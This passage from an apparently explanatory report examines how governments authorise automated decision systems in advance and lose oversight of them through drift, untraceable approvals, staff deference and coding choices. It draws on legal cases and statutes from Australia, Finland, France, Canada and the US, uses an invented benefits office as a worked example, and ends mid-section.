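# How public bodies lose oversight of automated decision systems they approved in advance

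## What it means to approve an automated system's parameters in advance

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or a case, or settles most of it. Public bodies use such systems to assess tax, pay benefits, issue fines and recover debts. Some systems follow fixed rules written by people, while others use a model trained on past data. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands a computer decides about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and that it decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used.

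Officials approve an automated tax system in advance instead of reading millions of returns before the assessments go out. An approval is the official act that permits a system to decide future cases with stated parameters. A parameter is a setting that fixes what the system does, such as a rule, a threshold, a data source, the group of people it covers or a spending limit. The approved limits are all the conditions within which the system may decide cases without a person consenting to each one.

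Official usage of "automated decision-making" is often wider than this. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, applies the term to software that only recommends a decision or only matches data, as well as to software that makes the decision itself. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards list six arrangements, ranging from software that offers an official some options to software that decides and acts with nobody involved. In one, the result takes effect unless a person steps in. How much is left for a person to decide matters more than the label. An official who confirms several hundred results a day by pressing a button is formally the decision-maker, even though the software has settled most of each case.

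### One approval, 200,000 decisions

The following benefits office is invented, and so are its figures. Each year it makes 200,000 automated decisions on whether it has overpaid someone. Its software compares the income that a recipient reported with the income that the recipient's employer reported to the tax authority. A senior official has approved these parameters:

- The software ignores any difference of 10% or less of the reported income.
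- It may recover up to $500 without human review. A larger debt goes to a caseworker.
- It covers only recipients who have a single employer.
- The office must stop the system if appeals overturn more than 2% of the year's decisions, which at this volume means more than 4,000.

If a recipient reported $20,000 and the employer reported $21,500, the gap is 7.5% and nothing happens. If the employer reported $23,000, the gap is 15%, and the software calculates how much the person was overpaid. It sends a demand if the overpayment is $430, but a caseworker decides if it is $620.

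An official who approves one recovery has a file to read, with a name, some payslips and perhaps an explanation. The official who approved the parameters had no files, because most of the cases did not exist yet, and had to judge whether 10% was a sensible margin and whether $500 was a small enough sum to risk taking from someone by mistake. That one approval authorised recoveries of up to $100 million a year (200,000 decisions at $500 each). A badly chosen tolerance wrongs everyone whose figures fall on the wrong side of it, not just the one person a caseworker would wrong by misreading a payslip. OPC lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation.

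Public bodies accept that risk mainly because of volume and cost. At fifteen minutes a case, the hypothetical office would need 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time staff. But the savings are usually smaller than they look. Paul Miller, the Ombudsman of New South Wales, warns in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that comparing the cost of building and running a tool with the wages it replaces leaves out later testing, maintenance and training.

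Equal treatment is the more principled reason. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once awarded student grants in the Netherlands. Women could receive less than men on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. A car cannot affect the decision if the software receives no data about it.

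An automated system cannot take a good excuse into account. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign was missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the automated system of fixed fines ended this. Software treats like cases alike only on the factors that its parameters record, and somebody has to choose those factors beforehand.

Choosing parameters in advance is hardest where the law grants discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes after considering the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, gives typical signs of discretion, such as a statute under which an official "may" do something or must decide whether somebody is a "fit and proper person". Nobody can consider a person's circumstances before knowing them, so advance approval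 suits decisions based on arithmetic and plain facts far better than those that require judgement.

### From statute to daily operation

Several documents and several groups of people stand between an act of parliament and a demand for $430. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a design process in which a team starts from legislation, policy and procedure and derives from them a set of business rules. These are the written instructions, between the law and the code, that state how the system should treat each kind of case. Programmers then turn the business rules into code. The people in charge differ from one public body to the next, but the usual pattern looks like this:

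| Link | Who usually controls it | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, often working from a ministry's draft | A power to recover overpaid benefit |
| Policy | Ministers and senior officials | Automate small debts and leave large ones to staff |
| Procedure | Programme managers | Compare the two income figures, then write to the recipient |
| Business rules | Business analysts, with policy and legal staff | If the gap exceeds 10% and the debt is $500 or less, send a demand |
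| Code | Programmers, in house or at a supplier | The program that carries out the rule |
| Daily operation | System managers, caseworkers and the bodies that supply data | Demands, referrals to caseworkers, appeals |

The approver normally works near the top of this chain, with documents in ordinary language, but the recipient is affected by what happens at the bottom. Each step down requires choices that the step above left open. "Income", for instance, might mean pay before or after tax, with or without bonuses. If the approval does not specify which, an analyst or a programmer will decide, because the program cannot run until someone does. The Ombudsman's guide warns that publishing the business rules does not show that the code applies them correctly, and it recommends that policy staff take part in test cases to check this.

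The public body may also not control the lower links. Miller mentions a social housing tenant who asked how the government calculated rent subsidies. A tribunal found that the department did not hold the supplier's algorithms and source code. A department in that position can approve a description of the software without being able to read the code.

### Discretion moves to the designers

The standard account of what this chain does to official power comes from Bovens and Zouridis. They started from the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who in 1980 used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over what each person receives. Lipsky argued that these officials in effect make policy through their daily choices. Bovens and Zouridis argued that in large agencies computers had taken those choices away from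 them, and that the agencies had passed through three forms:

- In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide the cases and computers at most keep the records.
- In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that assesses the case, and they have little room to depart from it.
- In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the central figures are the people who design it.

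Their account of the student grants agency shows how one form turned into the next. In the 1960s computers stored data and printed letters. To print standard letters, the agency needed standard categories of decision. Those categories required a standard method of assessment, which determined the facts the agency had to collect. By the early 1980s officials were formally responsible for each grant but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.

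According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term will mean and how one process connects to another. For example, the designers of the student grants system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread the rules would have got some students' expenses wrong, but the system applied the misreading to every student whose claim depended on it.

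As originally made, the claim covers only large agencies that process many similar cases under detailed law, preferably law with an if/then structure. It does not extend to teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis and colleagues cite a later study, by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), which found that front-line staff keep some freedom to interpret and that information technology hides this freedom without removing it. Staff can still influence a result through how they enter the facts. An approver therefore has to think about both the designers, who make choices more detailed than the approval covers, and the staff, whose remaining choices have become harder to see.

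A minister or senior manager must still approve a new application or a new link between databases, as Zouridis and colleagues point out, but the proposals come from staff below them. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building thinks up minor improvements and periodically presents them to management. A public body can approve each of these steps without ever approving the overall result. In their original cases, Bovens and Zouridis found that those in charge approved changes to the regulations and spending on computers, but nobody explicitly debated whether the overall transformation was desirable.

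Outside scrutiny does little to fill this gap in oversight. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that code that sets the terms of government decisions works much like law but does not go through the procedures that parliaments and courts use to examine law. Even reading the rules may not be enough. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, observe that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can follow, even when people wrote every rule by hand.

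### Four ways of losing oversight

An ordinary software error occurs when a program fails to do what its business rules require. If a programmer types 5000 where the rule has 500, the invented office will send out demands that a caseworker should have reviewed first. A tester who compares the results with the business rules will find the fault, and a programmer can correct it. Oversight can disappear in four other ways while the program runs exactly as its programmers intended. This is why Miller wants agencies to test whether the results are lawful, fair and reasonable, as well as whether the tool works as programmed.

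Sometimes nobody can find the approval. It may have been a signed memo or a line in the minutes of a meeting, and the people who remember it have left. Anyone who opens the office's code can see the figure of $500, but not whether a senior official chose it or a programmer entered it as a placeholder. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in the Dutch tax and child benefit systems "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts, because the programs were old and had accumulated additions over the years. Testers ordinarily find errors by comparing a program with an authoritative document, which they can't do if the document is missing. A register, meaning a maintained list of systems and the approvals under which they run, is intended to prevent this.

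In other cases the software changes without new approval. Suppose a manager who wants to recover more money asks the programmers to cut the tolerance from 10% to 5%. They rewrite the business rule, change the code and test it, and it works. The recipient with the 7.5% gap now receives a demand. Testers will not report a fault, because the program matches the business rule, but nobody with the authority to approve a 5% tolerance has done so. The same can happen when someone connects a new data source or extends the system to people with two employers. Each change may seem too small to raise with a senior official.

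Software can also stay the same when the law or the facts change. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Australian authorities unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024 because the software kept cancelling payments automatically after a new law required officials to consider each person's circumstances. Such code was right when someone approved it and has not changed since, so it still passes all its old tests. A change in the facts can do similar damage. If employers began to include holiday pay in the figures they report, the invented office would start to find "overpayments" among people who had reported their income correctly.

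Drift is a growing gap between what an official approved and what the system does, or between the approval and the law or facts it was based on. One safeguard is renewal, a new decision to let the system continue, which officials make on a set date or after a set event, such as an amendment to the statute.

Finally, staff may defer to the system, accepting its results without checking them because the system produced them. In practice, the opposite of deference is a check that can end in an override, where a person replaces the system's result. Rewriting the code does not fix deference, because the failure lies with the people whose job is to catch mistakes. Miller points out that the people who work with a tool in later years will often not be the ones who designed it, and he warns of "creeping control" by the tool. A 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, provides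 some early evidence for this worry. Legal quality rose strongly where an expert system supported the whole decision, and most of the errors occurred where it supported only part of it. In those cases, the civil servants had relied on it too heavily.

A system can also exceed its approval because staff defer to it, even if nobody changes a parameter. If a caseworker in the invented office accepts the software's figure of $620 without opening the payslips, the system has in effect made a decision above its $500 limit. If the staff who hear appeals also accept the software's figures without checking, they will uphold demands they ought to cancel. The share of overturned decisions will then stay below 2% however many demands are wrong, and the duty to stop will never take effect.

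## The legal power to approve, and what the approval must say

The official in the invented benefits office can set a $500 limit on automatic recovery only if the law lets software recover money. Legislatures normally give a power to an office-holder, such as a secretary or a commissioner, who may delegate it to other officials. That power does not necessarily extend to software. Countries have filled this gap in different ways, and they differ in how much the approver must write down.

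### Deeming provisions in Australia

Australian statutes treat a computer program's decision as an official's own, a legal fiction that lawyers call a deeming provision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, lets the secretary of the department arrange for computer programs under the secretary's control to be used for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law. A person who receives an automated demand can therefore appeal as if the secretary had made it, and the department cannot argue that no one made a decision.

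Under section 6A, the secretary need not put the arrangement in writing, list any thresholds, give reasons or publish it. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number of such provisions in federal acts at 46 as of 2024. Parliament added them one at a time, often without any safeguards.

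Deeming a computer's decision to be the secretary's does not make a wrong decision lawful. The secretary may not calculate a debt in a way the statute does not permit, whether by hand or by computer. Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, was unlawful for this reason.

### Finland's deployment decisions

Finland asks for far more on paper. PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, explains that under laws in force since May 2023 an authority must disclose its automated procedures, and it publishes its own deployment decisions for this reason. A deployment decision is the formal act by which an authority starts to use an automated procedure. Its contents come from section 28 d of the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. According to the text in Cyberday's *28 d §: Päätös käyttöönotosta*, a compliance company's copy of the section, the decision must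 contain at least:

- the reasons, including the conditions for deployment and the legal provisions that the authority applied
- a list of the documents on which the decision rests
- the planned date of deployment and the date of the decision
- the identity of the decision-maker
- contact details at the authority for anyone who wants to know more

The authority must make a new deployment decision whenever a change requires it to reassess the conditions for deployment. It must also keep each decision for at least five years, counted from the start of the calendar year after it retires the system. If it retires a system in March 2027, it must keep the decision until at least the end of 2032.

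On 14 October 2024 the KEHA Centre, a state agency that works with Finland's employment authorities, made such a decision about employment statements. The social insurance institution Kela, or an unemployment fund, relies on these statements when it decides on a jobseeker's benefit. Under the decision's two-sentence operative part, the centre will issue statements automatically to individual jobseekers at the start and end of a job search, provided the case meets the processing conditions.

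Nearly everything else in the document explains why the law allows this. An authority may automate a matter only if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The centre relies on the government's notes to the 2022 bill, under which two kinds of case qualify: those where the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts, and those where the law leaves room for interpretation but the authority has a settled practice of resolving such cases the same way. The centre says it automates some of each. It uses only fixed rules that people wrote in advance, not a model that learns. If a jobseeker volunteers a statement when given the chance to be heard, an official deals with it.

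Finnish law also requires a remedy. A jobseeker cannot appeal against an employment statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or can appeal against the benefit decision that follows from it. Every automated statement must mention that a computer produced it and where to find the deployment decision. For at least five years after a case closes, the centre must be able to show which processing rules it applied and at which stages an official took part. The document ends with the names of the head of unit who presented it and the department director who approved it.

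An outsider can learn from this who approved the system, when, and on what legal grounds, which is much more than section 6A guarantees in Australia. But no thresholds are given. The centre lists its processing rules among the supporting documents without reproducing them, and the list has no dates or version numbers. The English text also omits the planned start date, which section 28 d requires.

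The duty to make a new decision has a similar weakness. The centre would clearly have to review the legal conditions again if it replaced its fixed rules with a learning model, but it might conclude that they were unaffected if it moved a cut-off that sends certain cases to an official. The published decision would then stay the same even though the system treated people differently.

An authority can also stay outside the regime. PRH notes that Finnish law does not count a decision as automated when PRH's software drafts it and an officer checks and finalises the draft. An agency that works this way therefore needs no deployment decision, even if its officers confirm hundreds of drafts a day and rarely change any.

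### France and Canada

French law puts more weight on what the authority understands and less on a document. In 2018 parliament passed a data protection bill that let public bodies make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. A group of senators objected that administrators would hand their judgement to software, including software that rewrites its own rules. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC, reasoning that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria the authority had defined beforehand.

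The court relied on several conditions. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to anyone affected who asks. If that explanation would reveal a protected secret, the authority may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. If someone complains to the authority, it must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

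The court added that the authority must master (*maîtrise*) the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to that person's case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The requirement also affects purchasing, since the Australian housing department that did not hold its supplier's algorithms and source code would have had trouble meeting it. Because the requirement covers changes, a French authority must keep its understanding of the system up to date after it signs.

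Canada ties the signature to the stakes. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and which the government revised in June 2025, applies to federal systems that assist officials as well as to those that replace them. It therefore reaches the drafts that escape the Finnish rules. The directive is a government policy and gives no department the power to automate. That has to come from a statute such as the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which lets officers use automated systems to make decisions. Before launch, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, publishes the results and obtains an impact level:

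| Level | Expected effect on people | Who answers for letting it run | May software take the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Yes |
| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | No |
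| IV | Very high, permanent, irreversible | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | No |

This has the advantage that a minor system doesn't wait for a minister, while a grave one needs more than a programme manager's approval. But the level depends on the department's own answers to a questionnaire about its project. A score above 50% of the possible risk points puts a system in level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. A system at 52% then falls to level II, where it needs neither the deputy head's approval nor a human final decision. The precautions may well justify the lower level, but the people describing them are the people who want to launch the system.

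### Why discretion is the hard case

Advance approval suits decisions based on plain facts better than those that require judgement. Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a benefit. The first is open to anyone whom a certain database lists as a citizen, which a computer can check at least as well as a clerk. The second is open to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, so somebody has to judge how likely poverty is for each applicant, and two careful officials could disagree.

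Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries have long held that an official may not fetter a discretion, which means adopting a policy so rigid that individual circumstances can no longer make a difference. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry paid investment grants but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. It therefore refused British Oxygen a grant for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, although the company had spent more than £4 million on them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid held that a large authority may have a fixed rule, provided that it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

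A threshold does not fetter discretion merely because it is a number, but it becomes a problem when no excuse can change the outcome, as with the automated Dutch speeding fines. Miller concluded that if automation stops an administrator from exercising genuine discretion, the results are unlawful.

Another difficulty is whether a computer can "decide" anything when the law expects a person to think. Lawyers usually cite *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a judgment of the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court. A tax officer had typed details into a program that generated letters from a template. The resulting letter said that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000 from Mr Pintarich, which it described as including interest. He paid, and the tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had ever decided to waive it.

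The tax office won by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression with no mental process behind it, since the officer had not made up his mind to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that it would undermine fair administration if an authority could disown a letter in its own name by pointing to what an employee had privately thought.

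The ruling makes it risky to automate decisions without a deeming provision, because a person may rely on a computer's letter, pay in full and later find that no decision was legally made. A deeming provision removes the doubt about who decided by attributing the result to the office-holder, whether or not anybody thought about the case. It does not settle whether discretion can be exercised well when nobody has exercised it in the ordinary sense.

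### Australia lets computers make "evaluative determinations"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people in Australia with permanent and significant disability. On 14 May 2026 the Australian government introduced a bill to slow the scheme's growth (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). One part of the bill would let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, including action that involves an "evaluative determination". The bill defined this as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

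The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026) sets out the government's case. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, which staff could not do by hand. Many provisions are also discretionary only in their wording. For example, the agency may not pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that the claimant made it in time. This counts as an evaluative determination because satisfaction is a state of mind, but it only requires comparing two dates.

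The chief executive must first issue a standard operating procedure instrument for every evaluative determination that a program is to make. The memorandum describes the instrument as a decision tree in which the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and always no if E, F, G or H is present. A person decides all other cases. The chief executive must be satisfied that a computer can establish each circumstance objectively, and that the outcome is consistent with how the chief executive may decide. In the department's example, the program approves a claim for inexpensive equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan, and any other claim goes to a member of staff.

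This is similar in substance to the Finnish rule about settled practice, and it is a reasonable answer for claims processing. It is less convincing where the decision involves real discretion. The program refers a case to a person only if the case lacks the listed circumstances, so it treats a claim that fits circumstance E like any other E, even if the claimant has a good excuse. An instrument under which such claims are "always" refused is the sort of policy that the rule against fettering discretion normally forbids. Parliament may authorise it, because statute overrides judge-made rules, but still nobody considers the excuse at the first decision.

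Critics objected to the breadth of the power. Brennan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier Australian law had expressly authorised the automation of discretion. They wanted a general ban, with an exception where the automated result clearly benefits the person. UTS (2026), an article by two of the same three authors, conceded that automating simple, non-discretionary decisions would be less concerning. But the minister could add almost any provision of the NDIS legislation to the list by legislative instrument. If a provision involved evaluative determinations, the minister only had to be satisfied that adding it was appropriate.

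Brennan and colleagues also doubted that one person could correct the computer's errors. The bill let the chief executive replace a computer's decision that was not "correct or preferable", and barred the chief executive from delegating that power. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presents this as the highest level of accountability. Brennan and colleagues foresaw a bottleneck, with requests piling up in the office of somebody far from daily casework and under no duty to consider them. The volume of claims supports their concern. Even if only one claim in 10,000 went wrong, 660,000 claims a day would produce 66 errors a day. The department answers that existing rights of review remain, and that participants can also complain to the agency. But the bill did not create a right to merits review for types of decision that previously had none.

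The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do, and people entitled to notice of a decision must be told that a computer made it. Breaching either duty does not by itself invalidate the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing defends this as protection for participants, who would suffer if thousands of daily payments came into doubt. That argument is fair for payments but weaker for refusals, because a person who was refused would gain from the doubt.

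The bill passed despite opposition. In July, People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) called for a prohibition on automated decision-making. The government instead conceded more transparency, and the chief executive must now publish each standard operating procedure instrument in draft seven days before making it. Parliament cannot veto these instruments, though it can veto the minister's additions to the list of provisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the Senate's amendments of 18 August, lists no amendments to the part on automation.

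The bill is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026). People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026) reports that it received assent on 20 August and that the automation powers began a week later, but that how some systems will work is still undecided. In NDIS's *Changes for providers* (2026), the agency names claims and payments among the first uses of automation.

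In July the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, subject to exceptions.

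### When a software setting is in effect a rule

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule that binds people, it must usually publish a proposal and invite comments. Agencies need not do this for rules about their own organisation or procedure, and they don't do it for ordinary software updates. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that they should do it for some updates.

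His main example is the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which examiners must use when they first decide whether somebody qualifies for disability benefits. It takes them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, using screens with required fields, and produces a standard explanation of the decision. Judges who later review the case read that explanation. If the screens have no place for a certain line of reasoning, the judges will not see it and cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option.

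In version 9.0 of eCAT, the administration stopped examiners from inadvertently letting rule 204.00 dictate the outcome. The rule belongs to a set of tables that relate a claimant's remaining capacity for work to age, education and experience. The administration changed the software but not the regulation. Talbert sees this as a change in how the legal standard operates across all cases. But the word "inadvertently" suggests a more innocent reading. If the regulation never allowed rule 204.00 to dictate those outcomes, the new setting merely stopped examiners from making a mistake.

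His stronger example is the risk assessment tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. No regulation changed, but a change with that effect is hard to call a matter of internal procedure.

Talbert proposes treating a system as a possible rule if it meets three conditions. Officials must be required to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests. Its design must restrict them to fewer lines of reasoning than the law permits. Its output must also become part of the record that courts review. He describes the underlying question as unresolved. Courts currently look at whether an agency's action binds officials in practice.

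He would exempt small adjustments to thresholds, as long as they neither remove a line of reasoning nor materially affect the pattern of outcomes. In the invented benefits office, cutting the tolerance from 10% to 5% could expose thousands more people to a demand, so an official there could not treat it as a technical adjustment. An approver should record the expected effect of a parameter next to its value, because without a forecast nobody can say afterwards whether a change was material.

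### Broad and narrow approvals

A broad approval permits a class of decisions and leaves the details to managers and programmers, while a narrow one specifies the details and requires new approval for every change.

A broad power to approve automation lets officials correct a faulty rule the same day, and parliament need not pass an amendment each time the agency redesigns a form. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that the NDIS bill itself listed only four sections, on plans, claims, payments and prices, for which the department was confident about end-to-end automation. The bill left the rest to the minister because the systems were still being designed. Brennan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that parliament should not permit a system until the government can show that it works.

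Even the short list is broader than the reasons given for it. It includes all of section 33, which governs the contents of a participant's existing type of plan, but the department describes only one use for that section, which is sorting supports into groups. An agency that later wanted a program to decide more of the plan could rely on the same authority, although it would need a standard operating procedure instrument for any evaluative step.

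A dispute in New Zealand in May 2026 was about the same gap between a power and its intended use. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the responsible minister promised that a new welfare law would automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) objected that the bill allowed automation of any benefit decision. Both claims can be true, because the minister was describing her government's plans and the Green Party was describing what a later government could do without asking parliament again.

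Approvals can also be too narrow. A senior official who must sign every change will soon sign without reading, and staff who find the process too slow will look for ways round it. A statute can authorise automation in fairly general terms, provided that it identifies who is responsible and excludes decisions that require real discretion. The approval under it should be narrow wherever a setting determines who loses money or who gets a human decision. Managers can decide the wording of letters and the order of screens.

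If the secretary of the invented office had approved "the automatic recovery of small debts", a manager could raise the limit from $500 to $800 and still claim to be within the approval. At 200,000 decisions a year, the most the software could take would rise from $100 million to $160 million without a new signature.

### A model approval for the benefits office

The table below shows what the office's approval could look like. Both the office and the statute are invented. Under the statute, the office "may" recover overpayments but does not have to.

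| Parameter | Value | Reason | Legal basis | Approver | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income compared | Pay before tax, including bonuses, over the same 12 months | The benefit form asks for the same figure | Benefits Act s 12 (meaning of income) | Deputy secretary | Employers or the tax authority change what they report |
| Tolerance | Ignore gaps of 10% or less of reported income | In 2,000 old files, most gaps of this size came from the timing of pay | s 40 (power to recover) | Deputy secretary | A yearly sample of files no longer supports the reason |
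| Recovery limit | $500 per decision; larger debts go to a caseworker | Most recipients could repay this within three months | s 40; s 90 (use of computer programs) | Secretary | Benefit rates change, or anyone proposes a new limit |
| Scope | Recipients with a single employer | Tests often mismatched the records of people with several | s 90 | Secretary | Anyone proposes a new group or data source |
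| Replies | A reply within 28 days suspends recovery and goes to a caseworker | Recovery is a discretion, so somebody must listen | s 41 (power to waive a debt) | Secretary | A court rules on the waiver power, or caseworkers fall behind |
| Stop rule | Stop if appeals overturn more than 2% of the year's decisions (4,000) | A higher rate would suggest a fault in the rules | s 90 (secretary's control of programs) | Secretary | The system reaches the limit, or appeal rights change |

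The document would open with the details that Finnish law requires, such as the date of the decision, the planned start and a contact. The office should also add an end date, and the version number of the business rules so that an auditor can tell which text the secretary had in front of her.

The row on replies is meant to satisfy the rule against fettering discretion. Handling replies is cheaper than having a person review every case, but it protects only people who open the letter and write back. The office would have to decide whether that is enough for recipients who are ill or cannot read well. If it is not, the secretary should narrow the scope.

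The column of reasons will matter most to whoever takes over the system. If a manager asks to lower the tolerance from 10% to 5%, the deputy secretary can look up why it was set at 10% and have someone draw a fresh sample of files. If most of the gaps between 5% and 10% still come from the timing of pay, she has grounds to refuse.

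## Turning the approved rules into software and keeping the two matched

The secretary of the invented benefits office signed a table written in ordinary English. An analyst and a programmer have to turn that table into business rules and code, and somebody has to repeat their work whenever the law or the approval changes. People may notice a mistake in the first translation soon after launch, but if nobody updates the rules and code after the law changes, the software can go on applying the old law for years.

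### From a line of law to a line of code

The analyst uses section 40 of the invented Benefits Act and the secretary's approval to write a rule that sends a demand if the gap between the two income figures exceeds 10% of reported income and the debt is $500 or less.

A programmer can code the 10% test by dividing the gap by the reported income and checking whether the result exceeds 0.10, or by checking whether the gap exceeds one tenth of the reported income. For anyone who reported $20,000, both methods give the same answer. But if a recipient reported no income, the division is impossible, so a program using the first method will stop or skip the case. A program using the second method will compare the gap with zero and treat even $40 of pay as over the tolerance. Neither the secretary nor the analyst thought about this recipient, so the programmer decides what happens to her, possibly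 without realizing it.

Time limits cause similar trouble. The office must suspend recovery if the recipient replies within 28 days, but the 28 days could run from the date on the letter, the day it was posted or the day it arrived. In September 2024 Australia's employment department found that its software had started a 28-day clock too early. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the software counted from the notice of a missed obligation instead of the notice that told the person to get back in touch. People therefore lost two days in which they could have acted to save their payments.

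Exceptions get lost because statutes often keep them apart from the rule. For example, the power to recover a debt may be in section 40 and the power to waive it in section 41, and a court may have added a condition that appears in neither. An analyst who receives only section 40 will write a rule without those exceptions.

The word "may" is even harder to turn into software, because business rules take the form "if this, then that", which suits a duty better than a choice. If an analyst left out the approval's row on replies, recovery would become automatic, and the code would still pass every test against the business rules.

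In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The law professor Danielle Citron (2008) reports in *Technological Due Process* that by April 2007 programmers had introduced more than 900 incorrect rules while translating policy into code. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Citron argues that programmers who distort a rule in this way are in effect making new policy without public notice and comment.

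### A record that links law, rule, code and test

A traceability record is a table that links each line of law to the business rule that carries it out, the part of the program (or module) that runs the rule, and a test with a known right answer. It is more detailed than a register, which lists whole systems and their approvals. The benefits office's record might begin like this:

| Law and approved parameter | Business rule | Code module | Test case | Correct result |
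|---|---|---|---|---|
| s 12, meaning of income, as in force on 1 March | Compare pay before tax, including bonuses | Income match | Recipient reported $20,000; employer reported $23,000, including a $3,000 bonus | A gap of 15% |
| s 40; tolerance of 10% | Ignore gaps of 10% or less | Tolerance | Recipient reported $20,000; employer reported $22,000 | No demand |
| s 40 and s 90; limit of $500 | Refer larger debts to staff | Recovery limit | A debt of $500.01 | A caseworker decides |
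| s 41; replies within 28 days | Suspend recovery after a reply | Reply hold | A reply on day 28 | Recovery stops and a caseworker reads the reply |

Staff can use the record to trace from the law to the code or from the code to the law. If parliament amends section 12, an official can look up the section and find the rule, the module and the test that depend on it. A programmer who finds a module missing from the record can ask what authority it has. Some modules need none because they only do technical work, such as retrying a failed connection, and the record should label them as technical.

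The last column needs the most care. Whoever fills it in should work out the answer from the Act and the signed approval, without looking at the business rules. If they copy the answer from the business rules, the test will show only whether the code matches those rules.

### Demerits and penalties in Australia

Australia ran a large penalty system without such a record for seven years. The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018 and applies to people who must meet obligations, such as searching for jobs and attending appointments, in return for unemployment payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, reduces or cancels them. In late 2024 about 640,000 people a month had obligations under the framework, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an independent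 review that DEWR commissioned.

The framework sorts people into three zones:

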